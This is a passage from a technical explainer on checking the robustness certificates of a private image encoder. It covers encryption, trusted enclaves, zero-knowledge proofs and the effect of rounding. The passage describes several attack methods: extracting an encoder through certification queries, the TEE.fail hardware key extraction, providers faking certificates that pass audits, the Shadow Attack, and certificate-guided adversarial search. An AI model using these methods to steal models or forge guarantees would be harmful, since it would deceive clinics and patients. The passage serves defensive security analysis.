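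The clinic could learn more by changing its classifier. If it submits a classifier that returns only the first feature, the bound is 2 − 2ε. If the classifier returns only the second feature, the bound is 0.5 − 0.5ε. Together, the two answers give the clinic the sensitivity of each feature, which a single answer would not reveal. The clinic could then change one pixel at a time to find how each feature depends on each pixel. A nonlinear encoder would take many more queries, but each answer would still give the clinic information about how the encoder behaves near the chosen photograph.

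Secrecy also makes this harder to detect, because the provider cannot see that ε is zero, that the classifier is artificial or that the clinic has sent the same photograph a hundred times. A defence such as B4B, which monitors the feature vectors a user has received, has nothing to monitor. The provider can still limit the number of runs.

The parties could add one more hidden sign test and reveal only "certified" or "not certified". A client could still find the exact number by binary search, adding different constants to its classifier's score to see where the verdict changes. But it would learn only one bit per run, and with the largest tested network each run takes minutes and 31 GB of prepared data. This would make stealing much slower without affecting an honest client, whose search for a radius needs only these verdicts.

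### Smoothing under encryption

Randomized smoothing needs only forward passes through the network, so the clinic could use any method of private prediction and repeat it for every noisy copy. One such method is *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets the provider calculate with encrypted numbers. The clinic encrypts its photograph, and the provider runs the encoder on the encrypted version and returns an encrypted feature vector that only the clinic can decrypt.

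A certificate takes roughly as much computation as N encrypted predictions. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) measured 95 to 191 seconds per prediction for small CIFAR-10 networks on a laptop processor. The table shows roughly how long a certificate would take at their fastest and slowest speeds if one machine processed the copies one after another.

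| Noisy copies | At 95 seconds each | At 191 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 26 hours | 53 hours |
| 10,000 | 11 days | 22 days |
| 100,000 | 110 days | 221 days |

Qu and colleagues processed 100,000 copies without encryption in about 73 seconds, using a different small network. The provider could spread the copies over many machines, and this kind of encryption can sometimes process several inputs together, but the gap between encrypted and unencrypted running times is very large.

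#### An existing system

*Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference* (Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) introduced Phoenix, the first system to run randomized smoothing under homomorphic encryption. The client encrypts one input. The server makes copies, adds noise to them and runs the network on each. It then finds the highest-scoring label for each copy, counts the votes and performs the statistical test without decrypting anything. The client receives an encrypted prediction with a robustness guarantee. A second version guarantees fairness, in the sense that the model treats similar people alike.

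Finding the highest score is the hardest step, because the encryption supports addition and multiplication but not "if" statements, so Phoenix approximates it with polynomials. Doing this step under encryption also makes the provider's model harder to steal, because the client learns only a label and not the scores. However, protecting the model is not one of Phoenix's formal goals. It protects only the client's data, and only against a semi-honest server.

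Phoenix keeps the smoothing on the server so that the service can vouch for its own guarantees. Otherwise, a client might choose unsuitable settings by accident or on purpose. The clinic, however, wants the certificate for itself and owns the final classifier, so it could decrypt the feature vectors, run g on them and count the votes. This avoids the hardest step and keeps g secret, but it does nothing to prevent encoder stealing, because the clinic receives all the feature vectors.

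#### Noise that certifies nothing

A more recent system, *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026), also combines encryption with noise but does not produce certificates. The paper studies a malicious client that uses private predictions to develop adversarial examples. The client changes an image slightly and keeps the change if the score of the correct label falls. RobPI adds Gaussian noise to the scores so that the client often misjudges whether the score has fallen.

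On CIFAR-10, RobPI stopped 92% of attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label when attackers were limited to about 300 queries, and 63% of attacks that accepted any wrong label when the limit was about 200. Sending each image three times and averaging the answers reduced the 92% to 84%. Xue and colleagues found that noise with a nonzero mean restored most of the protection, which is surprising because a constant shift cancels out when an attacker compares two answers.

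RobPI gives no certified radius, because the smoothing theorem requires noise on the input. RobPI adds noise to the output, which the attacker's change has already affected. This noise makes adversarial examples harder to find, but does not guarantee that none exist.

### Do certificates survive encrypted evaluation?

The encrypted network only approximates the original, because CKKS, the homomorphic encryption scheme that both Phoenix and Kern and colleagues use, cannot compute a ReLU exactly. The provider replaces each ReLU with a polynomial that is accurate within a chosen range but grows without bound outside it. Developers usually choose the range by running the network on sample data. If a later input pushes even one neuron out of range, the error can spread and make the decrypted answer meaningless.

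Kern and colleagues found that this is easy to trigger. They built an encrypted network for MNIST digits and gave it digits from USPS, another set of handwritten digits. 5% of the unaltered USPS images pushed a neuron out of range. With a larger CIFAR-10 network, they could push a neuron out of range for 47% of images by rotating them slightly and adding a little noise. They checked some of the MNIST cases under real encryption, and all produced errors.

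Such failures do not make a smoothing certificate false, as long as the clinic also uses the encrypted network for everyday predictions. They reduce the predicted class's votes and shrink the certified radius. Noisy copies may be especially likely to cause failures, because the provider might have chosen the ranges using clean photographs. Gaussian noise also has no maximum size, so no range covers every possible copy. The clinic could solve this by clipping the noisy pixel values to a fixed range before encrypting them.

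A certificate from CROWN is more fragile because it applies to the original network, and it carries over to the encrypted network only if the clinic knows how far the two can differ. To bound this difference, Kern and colleagues use a CROWN-based tool to prove the range of every neuron, fit a polynomial over each range, and then bound the total error in the scores for every permitted input. If each score can be wrong by at most e, the margin can be wrong by at most 2e, so the certificate remains valid if CROWN's lower bound on the margin exceeds 2e.

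The size of e depends strongly on the activation function. GELU is a smooth alternative to the ReLU, and polynomials approximate it much better.

| Network | Polynomial degree | Error limit, ReLU | Error limit, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 neurons | 119 | 2.93 | 0.0003 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 247 | 49 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 247 | 111 | 18.6 |

The CIFAR-10 networks' scores run from about −15 to 20, so an error limit of 18.6 rules out almost every certificate. The actual errors are probably much smaller, since encryption lowered the larger GELU network's accuracy only from 77.3% to 75.1%. The encryption also adds its own error of at most about 0.0001 in these tests, but Kern and colleagues measured that figure rather than proved it.

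The same reasoning applies to an encoder. If each of 256 features can be wrong by e, the whole vector can be wrong by 16e, and the clinic must reduce R_F by twice that amount. With e = 0.0003, the reduction is about 0.01, which many clients could accept. With e = 0.93, it is nearly 30, and no useful certificate would remain.

Limited precision can cause false certificates even without encryption. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček, 2022) constructs a case in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies only 0.8 away. The smoothing theorem assumes that noise can take any real value, but computers round numbers. The paper also produces false certificates on CIFAR-10 and proposes a sound alternative. Encrypted smoothing would need similar care because it also rounds numbers.

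### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is a much faster alternative. It provides an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operating system and administrators cannot read it. The provider would load its encoder into the enclave, and the clinic would send its classifier and photographs over an encrypted connection. The enclave would combine the two networks, run any certification method and return only the result.

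Before sending anything, the clinic needs evidence that it is communicating with a real enclave running the agreed program, which *remote attestation* provides. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The clinic checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has inspected. The program could also include a fingerprint of the encoder's weights in the attestation report, so the clinic would notice if the provider switched encoders.

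The calculation inside the enclave uses ordinary numbers, so it avoids the polynomial approximations and most of the extra communication. Smoothing with 100,000 copies would take about as long as it does now, and the clinic could send one photograph and let the enclave add the noise. The enclave could also withhold exact bounds and reject suspicious queries. SecureCROWN cannot do either because the provider never sees the bounds or the queries.

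Intel and AMD sell server processors that can protect a whole virtual machine in this way, and Nvidia has offered similar protection on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that Nvidia's protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 10%, mainly because data takes longer to reach the GPU. No one seems to have published a certification service of this kind, so the slowdown for computing certificates is unknown.

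#### Physical attacks

The main weakness is that someone with access to the machine can attack the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. It works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, which lets an attacker recognize repeated values and work out secret keys. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and showed that the attack also undermined the protection of Nvidia's GPUs. Two other attacks from that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke enclaves on machines with an older type of memory. The device for Battering RAM cost about $50.

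A stolen attestation key is particularly serious for the clinic because a provider that had one could run the program on an unprotected computer, sign a false report that it was running in an enclave, and read every photograph. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their enclaves are designed to prevent.

Software attacks are also possible, because a program's timing and memory use can reveal information about its data. CROWN might leak information this way because it treats active and inactive neurons differently. SecureCROWN's formulas treat every neuron alike, so they could help here too.

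The clinic therefore has to trust the chip manufacturer, the program and whoever has physical access to the machine. If the provider keeps the server in its own building, the party with physical access is the one the enclave is supposed to keep out. It is safer for an independent cloud company to run the machine, but the clinic and the provider must then both trust that company not to attack the hardware or help the other side.

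Song and colleagues suggest a more limited use of trusted hardware, in which an enclave acts as the dealer in SecureCROWN. The enclave would generate random numbers and keys but never receive the photograph or the weights. To learn anything about the photograph or the weights, someone who broke into the enclave would also need the messages between the clinic and the provider. The provider already has those messages, so it should not control the dealer's machine.

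## How can a client check that the provider's certificate is true?

In the two-query service, the clinic sends its feature-space radius R_F, and the server returns an input-space radius R, which the clinic has to trust. If R is too large, there may be a photograph within distance R of the original whose feature vector is R_F or more away from the original's. Finding such a photograph refutes the certificate, but failing to find one does not prove the certificate true, because the clinic can test only a few of the possible changes.

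For the earlier two-pixel encoder, f(x) = (2x₁, 0.5x₂), at x = (1, 1) with R_F = 1.061, an honest server returned a radius of 0.514. A dishonest server might return 0.8. If the clinic raises the first pixel by 0.6, the feature vector moves by 1.2, which is more than R_F and exposes the false radius. Raising the second pixel by 0.6 moves the vector by only 0.3, so that test would miss it. A real photograph has thousands of pixel values and most changes to it have little effect, so random tests would rarely catch an inflated radius. The clinic could instead estimate how the features respond to each pixel value and test the most harmful direction, but this takes an extra query for every pixel value.

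Even a strong attack can fail to expose an exaggerated certificate. When Xia and colleagues attacked their smoothed version of CLIP, no change of size 1 succeeded, although nearly all the certified radii were below 0.75. A provider could have claimed a radius of 1 for every photograph, and that attack would not have disproved the claim.

The provider can also cheat while the clinic is testing, even if the clinic smooths through a features-only service and counts the votes itself. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) points out that the smoothing theorem requires answers that do not depend on earlier queries, and gives the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards. A run of 100,000 noisy copies of one photograph is easy to recognize, so a provider could return unusually stable features during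 the run and ordinary ones the rest of the time.

A provider could also compute correct certificates for one encoder and serve another. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) call this model swapping in *FairProof* and worry about companies that use different models for different customers. An encoder provider might do this because the spectral-norm penalty enlarges the radii but lowers accuracy. It could report radii from an encoder trained with the penalty and serve features from one trained without it.

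### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A *commitment* prevents the provider from swapping the encoder for another. It is a short string that the provider computes from the encoder's weights and publishes before clients use the service. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the provider cannot find other weights that match it. In a simple version, the provider adds a long random number to the file of weights and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. If all clients receive the same string, they know that any proof based on it concerns the same encoder.

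The provider then uses a *zero-knowledge proof* to prove facts about the committed weights without revealing them. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

Such proofs often rely on random checks. Suppose the provider claims that a matrix P is the product of M and N. The clinic could choose a random vector r and compare P·r with M·(N·r). If even one entry of P is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, as long as r is chosen from a large enough set. Zero-knowledge proofs apply such checks to committed matrices and mask any values they open, so the clinic can confirm that P = M·N without seeing the matrices.

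An enclave's attestation can also show that a result came from an agreed encoder. But Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that trusted hardware requires trust in its vendor and platform, whereas zero-knowledge proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions.

### How PANDA proves a CROWN bound

PANDA, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2026, combines zero-knowledge proofs with CROWN. It proves statements of the form

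C·f(x) ≤ u for every x within ε of x₀

Here C is a public matrix, u is a public list of limits, and "within ε" means that no pixel value differs by more than ε. For a classifier, C can subtract the predicted label's score from another label's score. With u = 0, the statement then means that the other label never scores higher than the predicted one.

1. The two sides agree on the photograph x₀, ε, C, u and the sizes of the network's layers.
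2. The provider runs CROWN on its own machine, using whole numbers in place of decimals. It commits to the weights and to every intermediate result.
3. It proves that each step follows from the one before. One type of proof covers the matrix arithmetic. Another shows that hidden numbers appear in a public table, which is how PANDA checks that CROWN separated positive coefficients from negative ones correctly.
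4. It proves that the final upper bound is no larger than u. The clinic checks every proof and rejects the certificate if any is missing or wrong.

The provider must also prove that it rounded correctly. To show that 37 divided by 10 rounds down to 3, it commits to the remainder, 7, and proves that 37 = 10 × 3 + 7 and that the remainder is between 0 and 9.

Running CROWN outside the proof saves a lot of work, because a result is often easier to check than to find. For curved activation functions, CROWN searches step by step for good upper and lower lines, but the proof only has to show that the chosen lines are valid. The provider could also run the binary search for the largest safe ε outside the proof and prove only the final answer, whereas a SecureCROWN client would need a separate run for each value of ε it tests.

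### Checking a curve at four points

An upper line must lie above the activation function at every point of the neuron's interval [l, u], where u is the upper end of the interval, not the list of limits. The interval contains infinitely many points, and checking a sample of them would miss any violation between two samples.

Checking the line at a few points is enough, because the gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope. For sigmoid and tanh, two common activation functions, the curve's slope rises until z = 0 and then falls, so it can equal the line's slope at no more than two points. If the line is high enough at those points and at both ends, it is high enough everywhere in between.

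Suppose the activation is tanh and the interval runs from −1.5 to 0.2. CROWN's upper line joins the end points of the curve and has a slope of 0.649. The curve has this slope at −0.682 and 0.682.

| z | tanh(z) | Upper line | Line minus curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, the left end | −0.905 | −0.905 | 0 |
| −0.682 | −0.593 | −0.375 | 0.218 |
| 0.2, the right end | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0 |
| 0.682 | 0.593 | 0.510 | −0.083 |

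The line is too low at 0.682, but this does not matter because 0.682 lies outside the interval. An ordinary program would check for this and skip the point. If the proof skipped it too, the clinic would learn that the interval ends before 0.682, which would leak information about the secret weights because the interval depends on them.

Zhong and colleagues avoid the leak by replacing the two cases with one inequality. If z₂ is the right-hand point of equal slope, the provider proves that

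(u − z₂) · (line at z₂ − curve at z₂) ≥ 0

In the example, the product is (−0.482) × (−0.083) = 0.040, so the line passes. If the interval extended to 1.5, the first factor would be positive and the second still negative, so the proof would correctly fail. The clinic learns only that the product is not negative. For the left-hand point, PANDA always requires the line to be high enough, even if the point is outside the interval.

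These rules reject some valid lines. If the provider raised the line in the example by 0.1, the line would still be valid, but the product would become negative. Rejecting such lines does no harm, because Zhong and colleagues prove that every line CROWN chooses passes. The rules for lower lines mirror these.

A ReLU needs less checking. Its graph bends upward, so a line that meets it at both ends of the interval cannot fall below it in between. The lower line is a·z, where the slope a must be 0 or 1. The provider proves that a(a − 1) = 0, which is true only for those two values, so the client knows that the slope is allowed but not which of the two it is.

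### What a proof costs

Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA mainly on networks that classify MNIST digits, using one processor core. The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters.

| Layers | Neurons per hidden layer | Activation | CROWN alone | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | ReLU | 0.0001 s | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| 3 | 1,024 | ReLU | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
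| 4 | 1,024 | ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| 4 | 1,024 | Sigmoid | 0.47 s | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| 4 | 1,024 | Tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

For the large ReLU network, proving the bound takes about 500 times as long as computing it. At this speed, one core could prove certificates for 100 photographs in a little over six hours. Checking a proof takes about 20 times as long as running CROWN, so the clinic would do better to run CROWN itself if the weights were not secret.

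The table checks account for much of the proving time, about 62% for the three-layer ReLU network. Proving time grows with network size in the same way as CROWN's running time, so neither the proof nor CROWN is practical for an encoder of commercial size.

FairProof, the earlier system by Yadav and colleagues, proves that a model treats similar people alike, for example that a loan decision does not depend on an applicant's sex. It fixes the sensitive attribute at each possible value, computes a certified radius for the remaining attributes, and reports the smallest radius. It handles only very small networks.

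A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each. FairProof's algorithm starts in the region around the input and works outward until it reaches a decision boundary. It measures the distance to the flat surface that contains each region's side, instead of to the side itself. This distance is easier to prove and never larger than the distance to the side, so the reported radius is never too large. On a standard German credit dataset, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 KB in size.

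However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Zhong and colleagues say that FairProof supports only about 100 parameters. They compared it with PANDA on one of FairProof's own networks, which has ten hidden neurons. FairProof took 66 seconds to prove the result and PANDA took 35, but FairProof's proof was much smaller and quicker to check. They then tried to generate five proofs with FairProof for the smallest MNIST network in the table. Four ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 GiB.

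### Does rounding make a proved certificate false?

PANDA proves that the provider carried out the rounded version of CROWN correctly, but not that the rounded version gives a true bound. PANDA rounds down when it rescales a number, so an upper bound can fall slightly below the true maximum. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established numerical soundness, even for the rounded network.

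PANDA's experiments are only partly reassuring. With 14-bit numbers, its bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 0.3% on average for the ReLU networks in the main results and by up to 6.3% for tanh. PANDA certified every image tested, but these were all images that CROWN had already certified. The experiments could therefore show that PANDA misses few true certificates, but not that it issues no false ones. Song and colleagues' tests of SecureCROWN were more informative about false certificates because they included images that CROWN could not certify.

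Azkaban, which Das, Ng and colleagues also released in 2026, accounts for rounding. It proves a different kind of bound propagation, called DeepZono, which represents a layer's possible values as a *zonotope*. Each neuron is a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If one neuron is 1 + 2e and another is 3 − 2e, where e is the shared unknown, their sum is always 4, whereas treating the two ranges separately would allow anything from 0 to 8. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) also uses this representation to study rounding.

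Azkaban adds an analysis of the range of values that each rounded number could represent, which Zhong and colleagues say provably keeps the certificates sound. They also say that PANDA generates proofs faster and that its proofs are much smaller. Azkaban's approach is still preferable for a clinic that wants a deterministic guarantee, though Zhong and colleagues suggest that PANDA could adopt a similar analysis.

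### Proving a bound on every feature

PANDA was tested on complete classifiers owned by the prover. The statement it proves could also cover an encoder whose client keeps the classifier, though nobody appears to have tested this. The statement has the form C·f(x) ≤ u, where f(x) would be the encoder's feature vector. If the matrix C consists of the identity matrix I stacked on −I, the inequality sets an upper and a lower limit for every feature. The encoder tested by Qu and colleagues has 256 features, so C would have 512 rows.

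For the two-pixel encoder with ε = 0.5, the first feature can lie between 1 and 3 and the second between 0.25 and 0.75. The statement would be:

| Row of C | Meaning | Entry of u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | The first feature is at most 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | The second feature is at most 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (−1, 0) | The first feature is at least 1 | −1 |
| (0, −1) | The second feature is at least 0.25 | −0.25 |

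The clinic checks the proof and finishes the certificate itself. The features start at (2, 0.5) and can move by at most 1 and 0.25, a combined distance of √(1 + 0.0625) = 1.031. This is less than R_F = 1.061, so the label is safe. The clinic could also put the limits directly into its classifier. The smallest possible value of v₁ + v₂ − 1 is 1 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.25, which is positive.

The provider would not need R_F or any other information about the clinic's classifier. It would also learn nothing about the classifier from the clinic's requests if the clinic requested the same values of ε for every photograph. However, the provider would disclose 512 numbers about how its encoder behaves around each photograph, instead of the one radius that the two-query service discloses.

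The provider could disclose less by keeping the limits hidden and proving only that the combined movement is below R_F. This calculation uses squares, sums and comparisons, which PANDA's components can already handle. The clinic would learn only that ε is safe, but it would have to reveal R_F to the provider. A clinic with a linear classifier could instead put its weights into C and get a bound on its own score, but that would reveal the classifier to the provider.

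The extension would also need a different measure of distance to match the two-query service. PANDA limits the change to each pixel value, while R limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A PANDA proof for ε covers every change of Euclidean length ε, because no pixel value can then change by more than ε. But it also covers far larger changes, so the limits could be up to √3072 ≈ 55 times too wide for a 32-by-32 colour image.

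The provider could correct this in the final step, where CROWN turns its linear bounds into numbers. The provider would commit to a number s and prove that s ≥ 0 and that s² is at least the sum of the squared coefficients. It could then use ε·s in place of ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It would have to make the same correction in the earlier layers.

### Which encoder produced the features?

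A proof about the committed encoder is useless if the server runs a different encoder on a patient's photograph. The clinic therefore also needs a *proof of inference*, which shows that a feature vector v equals f(x) computed with the committed weights. This proof matters most for everyday predictions, since an attacker would try to change those. If the provider used another encoder for the training photographs, the clinic's classifier might be less accurate, but certificates for the committed encoder would still be valid.

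*TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) makes proofs of inference more practical for large models. The input and output are public, the weights stay private, and the key that a client uses to check proofs contains commitments to the weights. Without special measures, such a proof needs more than 10 TB of memory even for a small vision transformer, an image network that uses attention.

TeleSparse reduces the work of proving in two ways. It sets unimportant weights to zero and leaves those multiplications out of the proof, because they contribute nothing to the result. It also rescales neurons to narrow the range of values that enter the activation functions, which allows smaller lookup tables. With a ReLU, for example, halving a neuron's incoming weights and constant and doubling its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. Together, these changes lower accuracy by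 about one percentage point. The paper reports reductions of 46% and 67% in proving time and memory, but its abstract and introduction assign these figures differently.

To combine TeleSparse with PANDA, the provider would have to certify the reduced encoder as well as serve it, because removing weights changes the encoder. The two systems also round numbers differently and use different commitments, so the provider would need either to base both proofs on one commitment or to prove that the two commitments contain the same numbers. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) may offer a way around the rounding problem on the inference side, since its system proves calculations in the standard 64-bit floating-point format without converting them to whole numbers.

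A clinic might not need a proof for every prediction. The provider could sign each feature vector, and the clinic could later choose some at random and demand proofs. If 1% of the answers came from the wrong encoder, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The provider must not know in advance which answers the clinic will check.

The clinic should ask for proofs about its own photographs, because checking a fixed set of test photographs gives much weaker assurance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built a model that could pass a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Their attack concerned accuracy, but a provider could similarly train an encoder to be stable only around known test images.

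### What PANDA leaves exposed

PANDA lets the provider prove its result without revealing the weights, but it doesn't hide the photograph, x₀, which is part of the statement that the provider proves. Even if the clinic and provider kept the proof between themselves, the provider would still see the patient's photograph. SecureCROWN hides the photograph but cannot stop a provider from falsifying the result.

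The network's design is also public, including the number and size of its layers. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) have begun work on hiding the design, noting that existing proof systems for convolutional networks reveal even details such as the connections that skip layers. Zhong and colleagues suggest adding dummy layers and weights to disguise the true sizes, though this would presumably slow the proofs.

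More seriously, the software that Zhong and colleagues tested does not hide the weights because, for simplicity, they used cryptographic components that lack the zero-knowledge property. They warn against using it to protect a confidential model. They estimate that zero-knowledge versions of the components would increase proving time by only a small constant factor, but no one has yet built and measured such a system. The 226 seconds is therefore the time for a certificate that a client can check but that does not keep the model private.

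### When rounding breaks a smoothing certificate

An honest client can also end up with a false certificate. In an example by Voráček and Hein, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 even though there is an adversarial example 0.8 away. The error occurs because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits.

An imaginary computer that keeps only three significant digits shows how the trick works. Adding noise of 0.0123 to a pixel value of 5.00 gives 5.01 after rounding, while adding the same noise to 0 gives exactly 0.0123. A classifier can use this difference to identify which original a noisy value came from. It subtracts 5.00, adds it back and checks whether the value has changed. The value 5.01 stays the same, but 0.0123 becomes −4.99 and then 0.01.

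Smoothing works only if no classifier can reliably tell apart the noisy copies of two nearby images, and rounding breaks this assumption. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that smoothing certified at a radius of 3 on all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images they used, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

A company that knew the test images in advance could exploit this by using the trick near those images and a normal network everywhere else, much as some car makers programmed diesel engines to pollute less during laboratory tests. An ordinary encoder is unlikely to behave this way by accident. In the reported tests of a standard network, the usual procedure and a sound one gave nearly the same results.

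Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the sound procedure draws each noisy value as a whole number instead of adding decimal noise. It uses probabilities calculated in advance to very high precision. The result is the same as adding perfect Gaussian noise and then rounding, and the smoothing theorem still applies because the rounding counts as part of the classifier. With this procedure, the one-pixel example gets a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

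This protection adds little computing time if the noise is reused. Voráček and Hein took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 to certify a CIFAR-10 image when they reused the same noise for all images, and 31.7 seconds when they drew new noise for each one. Reusing noise keeps each certificate valid at the stated confidence, but an unlucky sample can then affect many images. A features-only client can adopt the procedure without the provider's help. A two-query client needs a more complicated version because it adds noise to feature vectors, whose entries are not whole numbers.

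If the provider does the smoothing, the clinic also has to know that the noise was random, since the provider could try many sets of noisy copies and keep the one with the best result. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) builds on FairProof and proposes robustness proofs that use verifiable randomness.

Rounding errors can also make bound propagation incorrect, but Voráček and Hein consider this fixable because a program can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A provider that publishes a Lipschitz constant needs similar care because the power method approaches a layer's spectral norm from below. If the provider stops the method early, the constant will be too small and every radius based on it may be too large.

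### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use, but the Act does not require mathematical certificates. The article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. AI medical devices that need an outside assessment count as high-risk, and the clinic's mole classifier could be one of them.

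Under the text adopted in 2024, these duties start on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on August 2, 2026 for most other high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest for regulated products and December 2027 at the latest for the other systems, so a clinic should check which dates are in force.

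Article 25 requires a company that supplies a component of a high-risk system, as the encoder's provider does, to agree in writing with the system's developer on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. The article also protects trade secrets, so it does not automatically entitle the clinic to the encoder's weights. The agreement could instead require the provider to publish a commitment to the encoder and supply proofs for photographs that the clinic chooses.

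## What can still go wrong when the certificate is correct?

Suppose the provider is honest, rounding has caused no false certificates, and the clinic computes a certified radius of 0.2 for a patient's photograph. Every image within 0.2 of that photograph then gets the same label. But if someone altered the photograph before the clinic received it, the certificate applies to the altered version.

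Such a certificate still guarantees that a change smaller than 0.2 didn't affect the result, because the original photograph would then have the same label as the altered one. But the clinic doesn't have the original, so it can't tell how large the change was. A larger change could have moved the photograph well into a region where the classifier returns the wrong label, and a certificate computed there is just as valid.

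### Wrong labels with large radii

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, produced such images deliberately. Their method, the Shadow Attack, puts no limit on the length of the change δ. It looks for the δ that minimizes

L(x + δ) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂V(δ) + λ₃D(δ)

L is small when the classifier strongly favours a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The other terms, weighted by the λs, keep the change inconspicuous. C measures how far each colour shifts overall, V how much δ varies between neighbouring pixels, and D how much it differs between red, green and blue. The attack therefore tends to produce soft shading instead of speckled noise. Randomized smoothing certifies a large radius only when nearly all the noisy copies get the same label, so against it the attack averages L over 400 noisy copies.

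Smooth changes to an image can be long and still hard to notice. For example, darkening every value of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 5 levels out of 255 is a change of length 7.6. The table shows a smoothed classifier's average radii for unaltered images and for the attack images.

| Data set | σ | Unaltered images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
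| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack images had larger radii at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried just ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on that dataset.

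The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that tightens the results of bound propagation. When the certificate covered shifts of up to 8 levels in every pixel value, the larger networks certified a wrong label for an average of 33% of the attack images and the right label for only 29% of the unaltered ones. For shifts of up to 2 levels, the attack's success rate is about half in the results table but roughly 15% in the text.

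None of this contradicts the theorems. In one ImageNet example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.13, and the attack image, which had a different label, had a radius of 0.24. The label is constant within each radius, so the balls around the two images cannot overlap. The images must therefore be at least 0.37 apart, while the original's certificate covers only changes up to 0.13.

The clinic therefore can't treat a large radius as a sign that a photograph is genuine. Training the classifier against attacks doesn't solve this. When Ghiasi and colleagues tested a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier trained that way, the average radius was 0.60 for unaltered images and 0.65 for attack images. But they had the models' weights, while an attacker targeting the clinic would first need good copies of both the encoder and the clinic's classifier.

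### Certificates that help an attacker

A certificate can also make it easier to find a small change that works. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, describe an attack that uses the radius at every step:

1. The attacker gets the radius for the original image, say 0.3. No shorter change can work, so the attacker skips them all and moves just beyond 0.3, in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the two leading labels.
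2. The attacker gets the radius at the new image and repeats the step, staying outside every ball found so far, until the label changes.
3. The certificate now works in the attacker's favour. If the wrongly labelled image has a radius of 0.2, the attacker can move it almost 0.2 back towards the original, and the label is guaranteed to stay wrong. Repeating this shrinks the change further.

The attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller. The next table compares its results on smoothed classifiers with those of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack described earlier.

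| Data set | σ | Success, guided by certificates | Success, PGD | Median size, guided | Median size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

The medians include only successful attacks, so part of the guided attack's advantage on ImageNet, where it failed much more often, may come from leaving out the harder images. The attacks did not violate the certificates. On CIFAR-10, their changes to the images were typically 56% longer than the certified radius.

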